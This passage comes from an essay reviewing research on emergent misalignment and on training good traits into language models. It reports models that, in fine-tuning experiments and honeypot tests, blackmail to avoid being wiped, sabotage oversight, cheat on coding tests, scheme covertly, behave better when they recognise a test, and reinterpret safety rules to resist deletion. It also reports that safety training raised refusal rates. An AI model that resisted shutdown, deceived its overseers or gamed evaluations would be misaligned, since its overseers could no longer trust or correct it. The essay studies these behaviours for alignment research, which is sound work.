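Training on insecure code does not always have this effect. Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user wanted for a harmless educational purpose. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) both report that neither produced broad misalignment. The educational version is the more informative control because the code is still insecure, but the request changes what the code implies about its writer's intentions. A programmer who writes a flawed example for a teacher is being helpful, unlike one who carelessly or maliciously leaves a security hole in a stranger's website.

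A model could fit the insecure-code examples by learning only to write insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* cites 2026 research that may explain why it learns something broader. In that research, models given different harmful training developed a similar internal representation of general misalignment. This broad solution was more stable than a narrow one and fitted the training data better. In terms of the sum, training may lower T more easily than a single L_d.

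The 20% figure depends partly on how the answers are scored. In the procedure that *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes, GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and separately for coherence. Answers that pass the coherence check count as misaligned if their alignment rating is below 30. A slightly harsher judge can therefore raise the rate without any change in the model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate shifts substantially between judges and thresholds, and that it does not separate misalignment from a general loss of capability.

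The same paper reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful actions directly. A single T that training pushes up or down would not explain that difference.

### Wrong advice, by example and by reward

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether code was a special case. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, though the grader excluded absurd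 answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those.

These models learned by imitating wrong answers that another model had been instructed to write. They may have picked up the tone and attitude of those answers as well as the errors. A reward is only a number, so it carries much less information. Wang and colleagues therefore used RL to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers. Misalignment still appeared in many of the areas and grew as training continued. They infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

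The starting model also mattered more with reinforcement learning (RL) than with supervised fine-tuning. Versions of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned under RL than the ordinary version, whereas safety training had made no meaningful difference to how misaligned GPT-4o became under supervised fine-tuning. This fits how RL works, since it reinforces replies the model itself produces.

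Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought. Models trained with rewards for wrong answers sometimes referred to a different character, such as a "bad boy persona".

Bad behaviour did not always spread this widely. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The effect of training on a mixture of right and wrong advice depended on the share that was wrong. Just 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the broad misalignment that insecure code had caused.

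### Persona features

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a network's internal activity down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Their search had four steps:

1. They ran the test questions through the model before and after harmful fine-tuning and recorded the activity of 2.1 million features.
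2. They selected 1,000 features from those whose activity had increased most.
3. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original model, a technique called steering, and kept the ten that most strongly caused misaligned answers.
4. They looked at the texts that activated each of the ten, to work out what it represents.

The researchers call the feature with the strongest control over misalignment the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the feature directly and the behaviour changed as a result.

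In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get around safety training. It weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal behaviour. When they searched a million web documents for the origins of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

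Good behaviour may have its own features rather than being the absence of a toxic persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes features related to answering questions and giving advice. Training on bad advice weakens these features, and restoring them realigns a misaligned model. Many of them have little effect when used to misalign an aligned model, whereas the toxic persona feature can be used both to misalign a model and to realign one.

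A rival explanation is that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to represent personas at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* supports this with tests in which models trained on insecure code gave responses bunched near the top of the scale. Ordinary models playing toxic characters did not respond that way, though they would be expected to if the training had simply switched the model to such a character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects more generally that explanations based on internal features rely on subjectively defined manipulations and on particular training sets. The results from four further models partly answer this objection, but they cannot establish whether "persona" is the right name for what the features represent.

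### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general explanation of these findings. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate people and fictional characters of all kinds by learning to predict their text. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the AI system behaves. Training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt, so we can predict the example's effect by asking what that character is like.

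In its strictest version, the account treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character c:

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

where x is the prompt and y the reply. Suppose the Assistant is at first 1,000 times as likely to be a careful programmer as a saboteur. A careful programmer leaves a security hole in 1% of answers and a saboteur in 50%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 50, so after two of them a saboteur is 2.5 times as likely as a careful programmer. If the user asks for flawed code to show a class, both characters would supply it, and the odds stay where they were. This explains why the educational requests prevented the misalignment.

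Marks and colleagues think the strict version is probably too strong. If it were literally true, thousands of examples would make the saboteur character almost certain, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about a fifth of the questions. Part of the gap could arise because a sloppy or sarcastic programmer would also write insecure code, and because even a saboteur would answer some questions normally.

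The account also covers a case unrelated to harm, in which a model that had learned to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might have. The account also explains where the toxic persona feature comes from, because in pretraining documents that feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

The account implies that two replies with the same practical result in a scripted scenario can teach different traits. If the shop assistant can see a staff discount code and must keep it private, it could say that it has no code or that it can't share one. Both replies protect the code, but the first is a lie, so rewarding it should make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. Marks and colleagues give the same warning about training a model to deny knowledge of its confidential instructions.

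It is unclear how much of an AI system's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. A model trained to hold users' attention might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention, even though none of the characters has that aim. In another example, a user's unfinished message says that a coin toss will decide between a task Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and one it usually avoids. The model completed the message with the result that leads to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model typically gave the two results about equal probability. So post-training also influenced what the model wrote as the user.

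### Rewarding good traits

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. The study began with fifteen traits, including truthfulness (making the strongest claim the evidence supports) and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). Other traits included planning for what could go wrong, applying standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places, and handling conflict without giving in or escalating.

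A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one of twelve domains, including health, law, creative writing and mathematics. The researchers guided the model towards cases with competing values, conflicting interests, adversarial framing or uncertain facts, where neither a blanket refusal nor ordinary helpfulness would be enough.

Each conversation came with its own rubric. In a health conversation, a user writing a blog post on turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. The rubric rewards retracting the claim, inventing no new citations, separating the evidence on Crohn's from that on another bowel disease, and offering only claims the user can check. In an engineering conversation, a director wants brighter lights on 620 robots in time for a tour in 50 minutes. The rubric rewards the least risky workable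 plan, with a way to undo it and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL training data, and the rest was standard RL data. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power on standard data alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline scored 0.406. This is the mildest test of generalisation. For a harder one, Jagadeesh and colleagues used 53 evaluations built independently of the training data, and they trained further models in which different material made up the 5%.

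| Conversations and reward in the 5% | Tests | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains, traits rewarded | 53 independent evaluations | 44 better (30 significantly), 3 significantly worse |
| Health only, traits rewarded | 19 non-health evaluations | 17 better (14 significantly), 1 significantly worse |
| Health and science left out, traits rewarded | 10 health and mental health evaluations | Better, with gains similar to those from all twelve domains |
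| All twelve domains, generic helpfulness rewarded | 10 representative evaluations | No significant gain |

The average gain was 9.1 percentage points across the 53 evaluations, and the health-only model gained an average of 11.3 points across its 19. One of those 19 uses coding tasks that a model cannot solve honestly. The health-only model had no extra training on code, yet it scored 0.400 for not cheating, compared with 0.136 for the baseline. But on a set of misalignment questions from Betley and colleagues, it scored only 3.7 points higher than the baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

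### The same conversations with a different reward

The health-only model shows that the gains do not depend on practising the test topics. But the training conversations are also difficult and full of conflicting interests, and standard RL data may contain few like them. Practising them might have helped the model whatever the grader rewarded.

The helpfulness run used the same conversations as the main run, but its grader rewarded generic helpfulness and following instructions instead of the trait. Scores didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven. The gains therefore came from what the grader rewarded, not from the conversations alone.

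This control also suggests that the trait-trained model's gains don't come from an unlucky baseline run. The study's error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between repeated training runs, so a single poor baseline run could make every other model look good. The trait-trained model also solved 30.5% of a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 23.4% for the baseline, and that gain is hard to attribute to lessons in fairness or honesty. But if the baseline had merely been unlucky, the model with the helpfulness reward should have beaten it too, and it did not.

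The control doesn't rule out that more precise grading caused part of the difference, regardless of which traits were graded. The trait rubrics were specific to each conversation, while the helpfulness grader may have applied a more general standard. A run with equally detailed rubrics about something neutral, such as layout and tone, would test this.

### Refusals, weak correlations and real users

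A model can score better on many safety tests by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the two models only on questions that neither refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

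That average overstates how well the training generalised, because seven of the 20 evaluations test the trained traits with conversations of the same kind as the training set. Scores improved by an average of 0.20 on those seven and about 0.06 on the other 13. On questions that neither model refused, scores improved by 0.002 in a test of scheming and worsened by 0.003 in a test of deception in the chain of thought. These two tests therefore provide no evidence that the model became more honest when it answered. However, refusing may be the right response in such tests, and excluding refusals may remove the cases in which the model improved.

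The change in behaviour looks clearer for cheating on code, where refusals fell from 3.4% to 1.7% and the score on questions that neither model refused rose from 0.145 to 0.364. However, a separate analysis in the same paper found hardly any difference in misbehaviour on impossible coding tasks (49.7% of cases for the baseline and 47.3% for the trait-trained model), which weakens this result.

If a common tendency T drives behaviour in many domains, models that do well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this on 13 OpenAI models with 33 evaluations. The average correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings of the models and 0 means unrelated rankings. Randomly shuffled scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. The average fell to 0.063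 after the researchers removed the effect of general capability. A single factor explained 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% in shuffled data.

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that most of what each evaluation measures is specific to it, though models from a single developer may be too similar for strong correlations to appear. The gains on 44 evaluations may also reflect improvements in several separate tendencies rather than one common tendency, since the reward covered fifteen traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may share underlying features with the training traits, such as a need for honesty, and regard this as part of their hypothesis. If they do share features, the tests are out-of-distribution in topic and format, but less clearly so in the behaviour they require.

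Alternatively, the trait-trained model may behave better only when it recognises a test. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use privacy-protected data from real users, so their prompts look less like tests. The model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 points, which implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37, roughly three times as large. The model may behave better when prompts seem artificial, or real conversations may offer fewer opportunities to misbehave.

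Nobody seems to have independently replicated the study yet. It used OpenAI's own models and many of its internal evaluations, so others would find it hard to repeat exactly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, nobody has directly compared the method with Anthropic's approach, which puts more weight on teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour.

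### Does good behaviour spread, or does it form islands?

One view is that good behaviour spreads between domains, as bad behaviour does. The opposite view is that a trained model is honest about the subjects and formats it has practised and unreliable everywhere else. The health-only result is hard to explain if training only changes behaviour in the domain where it takes place. But Gupta and colleagues' models refused harmful requests in chat and carried out some of the same requests with tools, as one would expect on the second view. The spread of bad behaviour can also be limited. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models to cheat on coding tasks. The models also cheated in very different coding environments, but did not show the extreme misbehaviour that the term "emergent misalignment" suggests.

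Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the trained behaviour persisted when they told the models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt to play a careful medical adviser improved both models about equally, so the trained model had not just become less responsive to instructions. These results support a lasting change in the model's tendencies, at least in health.

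They then fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been through trait training and one that had not yet had any RL. The table shows how each model's score changed.

| Evaluation | Model before RL | Model after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
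| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | −0.27 | −0.16 |

In the model without RL, bad medical training did about as much damage outside health (an average loss of 0.36) as within it (0.33), which is the pattern a drop in T would produce. In the trait-trained model, the losses averaged 0.26 in health and only 0.10 elsewhere. The comparison is rough because the scores come from different tests, but it suggests that the effects of the same harmful training can spread across domains in one model and stay mostly within the trained domain in another.

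The comparison model had no RL at all, so it is unclear whether the traits or RL in general made the difference. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that a large amount of any RL might make existing behaviour harder to dislodge. Fine-tuning the standard RL baseline on the same bad medical advice would separate the two effects. It is also unclear how long the protection lasts, since a longer course of harmful training might eventually lower T as well.

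The persona account gives a reason to expect good behaviour to spread less reliably than bad. Few honest characters would sabotage a stranger's code, so a single insecure answer is strong evidence against honesty. But many dishonest characters would state a kettle's warranty correctly, if only because the customer could easily check it. Suppose an honest assistant and one that lies only when it can get away with it both correct the customer 95% of the time. A thousand kettle scenarios would then not change the odds between them. Scenarios in which a lie would please the customer and seem impossible to detect could change those odds, provided the grader has the correct answer and the assistant does not expect it to.

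## Teaching actions compared with teaching reasons

Scripted scenarios can teach an assistant what to do without determining which reason it learns for doing it. Suppose every customer in a shop's training set claims a longer warranty than she has, and the assistant is rewarded for correcting her. It might learn to correct her because she will make plans based on the answer, or because false warranty claims cost the shop money. Then a customer writes that she wants to buy a new kettle because hers has broken and its warranty has run out. According to the shop's records, the warranty has eight months left. An assistant that learned the first reason would tell her this, but one that learned the second would sell her a new kettle, because correcting her would not save the shop money.

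The designer could add customers who underestimate their warranties, but other pairs of reasons would still fit all the scenarios. The alternative is to teach the reason along with the action. The hypothesis is that the same examples of right action can fit more than one principle, and that stating the reasons narrows down which one a model might learn.

Correct replies about kettles may not change the odds that an assistant is honest rather than lying only when it can get away with it, but explanations could. Suppose an honest assistant would say in 20% of its replies that the customer deserves the truth even when she can't check it, and the occasional liar would say this in 10%. Each training reply with that explanation would double the odds of honesty, and ten would multiply them by 1,024. But if the liar would give the explanation just as often, the odds wouldn't change. A model can learn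 to recite reasons like any other behaviour, so only experiments can settle whether teaching reasons helps.

Developers can add reasons at several stages of training. In SFT, the example replies can include reasons for what the assistant does. In synthetic document training, the model learns from generated texts that explain how an assistant behaves and why, written to resemble pretraining data such as blog posts, reports and stories. In RL, a grader can score replies against a written statement of principles. Most of the evidence comes from SFT and synthetic documents, so it applies only indirectly to reward training.

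### Advice to people with dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In one test, a model working as a company's email agent reads that an employee is about to wipe it, and also finds messages about his affair. Tests like this, which give the model a tempting way to misbehave, are called honeypot evaluations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for training that would stop such behaviour in its Claude models. Its main measure is the average rate of misbehaviour across three honeypots: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 22%.

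Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations very close to the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for instance by sabotaging a rival AI system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically, roughly 30 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The rate fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model, which supplies the reward in Anthropic's training on human feedback, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model scored behaviour inaccurately in such settings, which would also make it a poor source of rewards there.

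The researchers then generated new replies by giving the model additional instructions, such as to oppose deception, admit uncertainty about the right course and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant again resisted temptation in every transcript, but it now reasoned more about its ethics and values. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%. A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

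The experiment compares brief reasoning with fuller reasoning, because the original transcripts already included some reasons. In one of them, an assistant that assesses damage to boats declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. In a transcript from the improved set, the assistant lists its obligations, grants that the staff have a fair complaint about how managers are comparing the assistant with another system, and looks for a legitimate way to raise the complaint.

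The most surprising results came from a dataset in which the assistant faces no temptation itself. It advises a user who has a dilemma, usually one where breaking a norm or evading oversight would help with a reasonable goal. In one conversation, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number. It asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating reversible measures while leaving people in control of those that could cause serious disruption.

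| SFT data | Tokens | Average misbehaviour on three honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, assistant resists | about 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, assistant resists with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More honeypots of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

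Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of data that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

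The advice differs from the tests in format and role, but less in moral content. The researchers began writing it by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its interests, and asking for relevant principles.

The last row of the table shows the result of leaving out the final step in preparing the advice. In that step, a fresh copy of Claude reread each reply next to the relevant section of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave, and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this rewriting, training on the advice left misbehaviour at 19%, barely below the starting rate. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' messages raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. So practising with dilemmas did little by itself, and the content of the replies made the difference.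 But the rewriting could have improved the replies' judgement, tone and accuracy as well as their reasons. The comparison therefore establishes only that the replies mattered more than the prompts, which is weaker than Kutasov and colleagues' conclusion that reasons matter more than actions.

They turned off the models' private reasoning for these datasets, so the reasons discussed here are the ones a user would read. They mostly used SFT because it let them try many variants quickly, but they report similar effects when using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards.

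### What a model expects an AI to do

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Training meant to teach good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, training on other skills might have generalised badly, or safety training might have left a gap. They favour the third explanation. Claude 4's safety training was almost entirely chat, with no examples of an agent using tools. They argue that in situations safety training does not cover, a model reverts to what it learned to expect in pretraining. An email agent discovering a plan to wipe it resembles the opening of a dramatic story, and many AIs in science fiction would fight back.

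To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved often as Claude, and considerably more often under other names. One would expect this if safety training had mostly shaped one character and the model sometimes stopped acting as that character, which fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues.

If expectations from pretraining cause the misbehaviour, changing them should reduce it, even without examples of the right reply. The team took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that act in line with the constitution, and then gave it SFT on ordinary chat. It misbehaved significantly less on the honeypots than a model given the same SFT but no stories, though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. A much larger collection of stories and documents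 about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

Models recalled the constitution less accurately and invented more of its content when Kutasov and colleagues turned the documents into conversations, in which a user asks about the assistant's values and gets the same information in reply. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas training on chats may also teach the assistant to invent answers.

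Models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, which has been taken as a sign that the training went beyond memorisation. However, a larger set of documents could improve both scores separately, so the correlation is weak evidence. There is also evidence against this interpretation, because after the training models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. A model can therefore know a character's principles without fully adopting the character. Even Claude Opus 4.5 had this gap between its two sets of answers.

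Stories can give a character's reasons by narrating its thoughts. The team added about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Depending on the test, misbehaviour fell by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with documents alone. They are unsure what caused this, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work equally well. If so, the narrated reasoning might not be what reduced the misbehaviour.

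Two of their experiments used RL. In one, they gave further RL on harmlessness to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had already trained on constitution documents. The benefits of the documents lasted throughout the RL. But harmlessness rewards encourage behaviour that the constitution also encourages, so this does not show that the benefits would last under rewards that conflict with it.

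The other RL experiment varied the scenarios. The original scenarios were chats in which a user makes a harmful request, usually with a short system prompt or none. The team added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to some of these chats but left the users' messages unchanged. Although the tools were never useful for the task, scores on the honeypots improved faster during training than with the plain chats alone. The effect was small but significant, and it came from more varied scenarios, without any added explanation of why harmful requests are harmful.

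Kutasov and colleagues do not present any of this as a replacement for good RL, and do not believe it would stop a model from learning to exploit a grader in environments that encourage this. They ran most of the experiments on small and mid-sized models and tested a limited set of situations, and other developers may get different results. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in newer models from several developers, including Anthropic. They found some in new scenarios, including unauthorised interference with a research project and help in concealing fraud. Because they were looking for failures, their results cannot be used to rank models fairly, but they do show that a model can score well on the original blackmail tests and still misbehave in other ways.

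### The same cheeses with different reasons

The rewriting experiment changed the replies in many ways at once. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test that kept the examples identical and changed only the stated reason. The examples were chats in which an assistant states preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences might reflect a wider preference for affordable things, a wider preference for American things, or just a liking for those cheeses.

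The team wrote two specifications, documents that describe how a model should behave. One explained the cheese preferences as a matter of valuing affordability, and the other as a matter of attachment to America. They generated many documents discussing each specification and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on each set. They then applied SFT to both copies using the same cheese chats. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

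To check whether the documents alone had taught each model its value, Li and colleagues trained models on the documents and general chat without the cheese examples. The values appeared more weakly, so both the examples and the explanations contributed. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and mentioning both in the same documents was not enough.

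Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. It explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust arguments that the end justifies the means. The models learned from documents about this specification, then from SFT on single exchanges that followed it. In the tests, the models acted as an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent this.

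| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned actions | Qwen3-32B, misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of the above | 68% | 54% |
| SFT with reasoning about the specification | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a version of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about a written specification before it answers. Neither documents nor SFT alone worked nearly as well as the combination. The tests differ greatly from the training chats in format, since the agent has to work through long material, use tools and discover the opportunity for itself. The subject of the tests is less new, because the specification was written about exactly this temptation.

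SFT could partly make up for missing documents. With 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer SFT examples to reach a given result. But when Li and colleagues used up to 80,000 examples, deliberative alignment caught up on Qwen3-32B, and both methods came close to zero. On this test, the documents helped most when there were few demonstrations, though a harder test might still show a difference between the methods when there are many.

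Li and colleagues also compared reasons with more detailed rules. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added subrules until it was as long as the second. Explanations and subrules both reduced misaligned behaviour. Their effects differed more clearly on what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. For example, a model may argue that its own deletion is an irreversible action that a rule tells it to prevent. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% with bare rules to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 2% with subrules and 0% with explanations.

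This would be expected if knowing a rule's purpose limits how a model can read it. A rule against irreversible actions might seem to cover deletion from its wording alone, but that reading is hard to defend if one knows the rule exists to keep humans in control. Still, subrules also gave the models much of the benefit.

### Reasoning from a written specification

Deliberative alignment adds reasoning to training differently. In the supervised fine-tuning stage, the model receives a prompt and a specification, and writes a chain of thought that applies the relevant parts of the specification before it answers. Developers then remove the specification from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer. In a later reinforcement learning stage, a grader rewards answers that comply with the specification.

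OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a large test of this method, run jointly with Apollo Research, an outside group that led the evaluations. The test targeted covert action, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The specification forbids covert action and strategic deception, requires the model to report violations and treat doubtful cases as violations, and rules out excuses such as serving the greater good.

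Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained. Different researchers had built these evaluations independently of the training environments, with different methods and for different uses, so they are a stronger test of generalisation than new scenarios from the same source.

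Deception, such as falsely claiming to have fixed a user's code, fell only from 31.4% to 14.2% in conversations that represent ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI warns against comparing this result directly with the thirtyfold drop because the methods differ, and does not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, since the trained models recognised tests more often. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited this recognition out of a chain of thought, and rarer when they added it. Better recognition of tests may therefore explain part of the thirtyfold drop.

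The study also provides limited evidence about teaching reasons, because its specification is mostly a list of prohibitions and duties, with a brief appeal to the company's mission. The models learned to recall and apply these rules, so the result supports explicit reasoning about rules but leaves open whether justifying each rule would add anything.

*SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) used both SFT and RL to train Qwen 3.6-27B. The model received a specification that explained the principles in it. It then wrote its own training dilemmas and rubrics, checked and revised them, and later graded its own replies. The dilemmas came in pairs that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether somebody has authorised an action. For the shop, a pair might consist of two identical messages about a three-year warranty, with records that confirm the claim in one case and contradict it in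 the other. An assistant that always contradicts the customer fails one of them. The examples themselves therefore rule out some of the rules a model could otherwise learn.

In the RL version, the reward is the share of rubric items a reply satisfies, multiplied by the share of the specification's eight sections it follows. A reply that satisfies four of five rubric items and follows six of the eight sections scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. All training used single exchanges, but two of the main tests involved agents with tools.

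| Test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical acts by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Harm score on harmful tool requests | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Pursuit of power-seeking and similar goals | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| Correct final answer after the user objects | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

SFT matched or beat RL on all four. The method also beat a version of deliberative alignment, which reduced the email agent's rate to 11.6% with SFT and 25.1% with RL. The model wrote that baseline's simpler prompts without the specification or the checking and revision process. The last row, which is closest to the shop assistant's task, improved by only about two points.

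Zhang and colleagues also tested a specification with detailed subrules, which performed about as well as the one with explained values. A specification with only the titles of the principles reduced misalignment less. Detail therefore helped, whether it came as subrules or as reasons.

Switching off the model's chain of thought at test time gave better evidence of learned reasoning. In the email agent test, this raised the SFT model's rate of unethical acts from 3.8% to 38.4% and the RL model's from 9.0% to 32.5%. The untrained model's rate rose only from 79.1% to 84.0%. Much of the improvement from training in this test therefore depended on the model thinking before it acted, though a substantial part remained without it. Results on the other tests were less consistent. Without a chain of thought, the SFT model's harm score on tool requests fell further, to 9.5, but the model also completed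 fewer harmless tasks.

### Concern for animals without moral argument

Training on documents can change a model's values even when the documents contain no arguments for those values. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animals because ordinary safety training includes little about it, which makes the effect of new data easier to see. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 generated documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The documents resembled institutional reports and contained no instructions to care about animals. They presented attention to welfare as a normal part of competent work that leads to better results.

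The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, urban planning and fictional species. A language model graded the answers for qualities such as minimising harm and sensitivity to the number of animals affected. The copy trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for the copy trained on questions and answers.

Training on the documents covered 5.12 million relevant tokens, about 27 times as many as the 0.19 million covered by training on the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that they therefore cannot attribute the difference in results to format alone.

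The evidence that the effect spread is firmer. The model trained on animal documents showed significantly more compassion towards humans, whom its documents never mentioned, than a control model trained on documents about urban density produced in the same way. In another experiment, documents stating that AI assistants naturally develop empathy for animals raised scores more than documents that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI. As with Kutasov and colleagues' stories, describing what AIs are like helped.

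The advantage on the animal test did not last. After 2,500 examples of unrelated SFT, the copy trained on documents had dropped from 77% to 48%, while the other copy scored 42%. After 5,000 examples, both scored about 52%. The effects of Anthropic's constitution training did last, and the small model, the small set of documents or the choice of unrelated SFT could explain the difference. A developer who adds values through documents before the rest of a model's training needs to check that the model still has those values at the end.

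### Better data, more variety or learned principles

The results of the experiments on advice, cheese and specifications all have the same three possible explanations. The training data that included reasons may have been better, it may have been more varied, or the models may have learned principles from the reasons and applied them.

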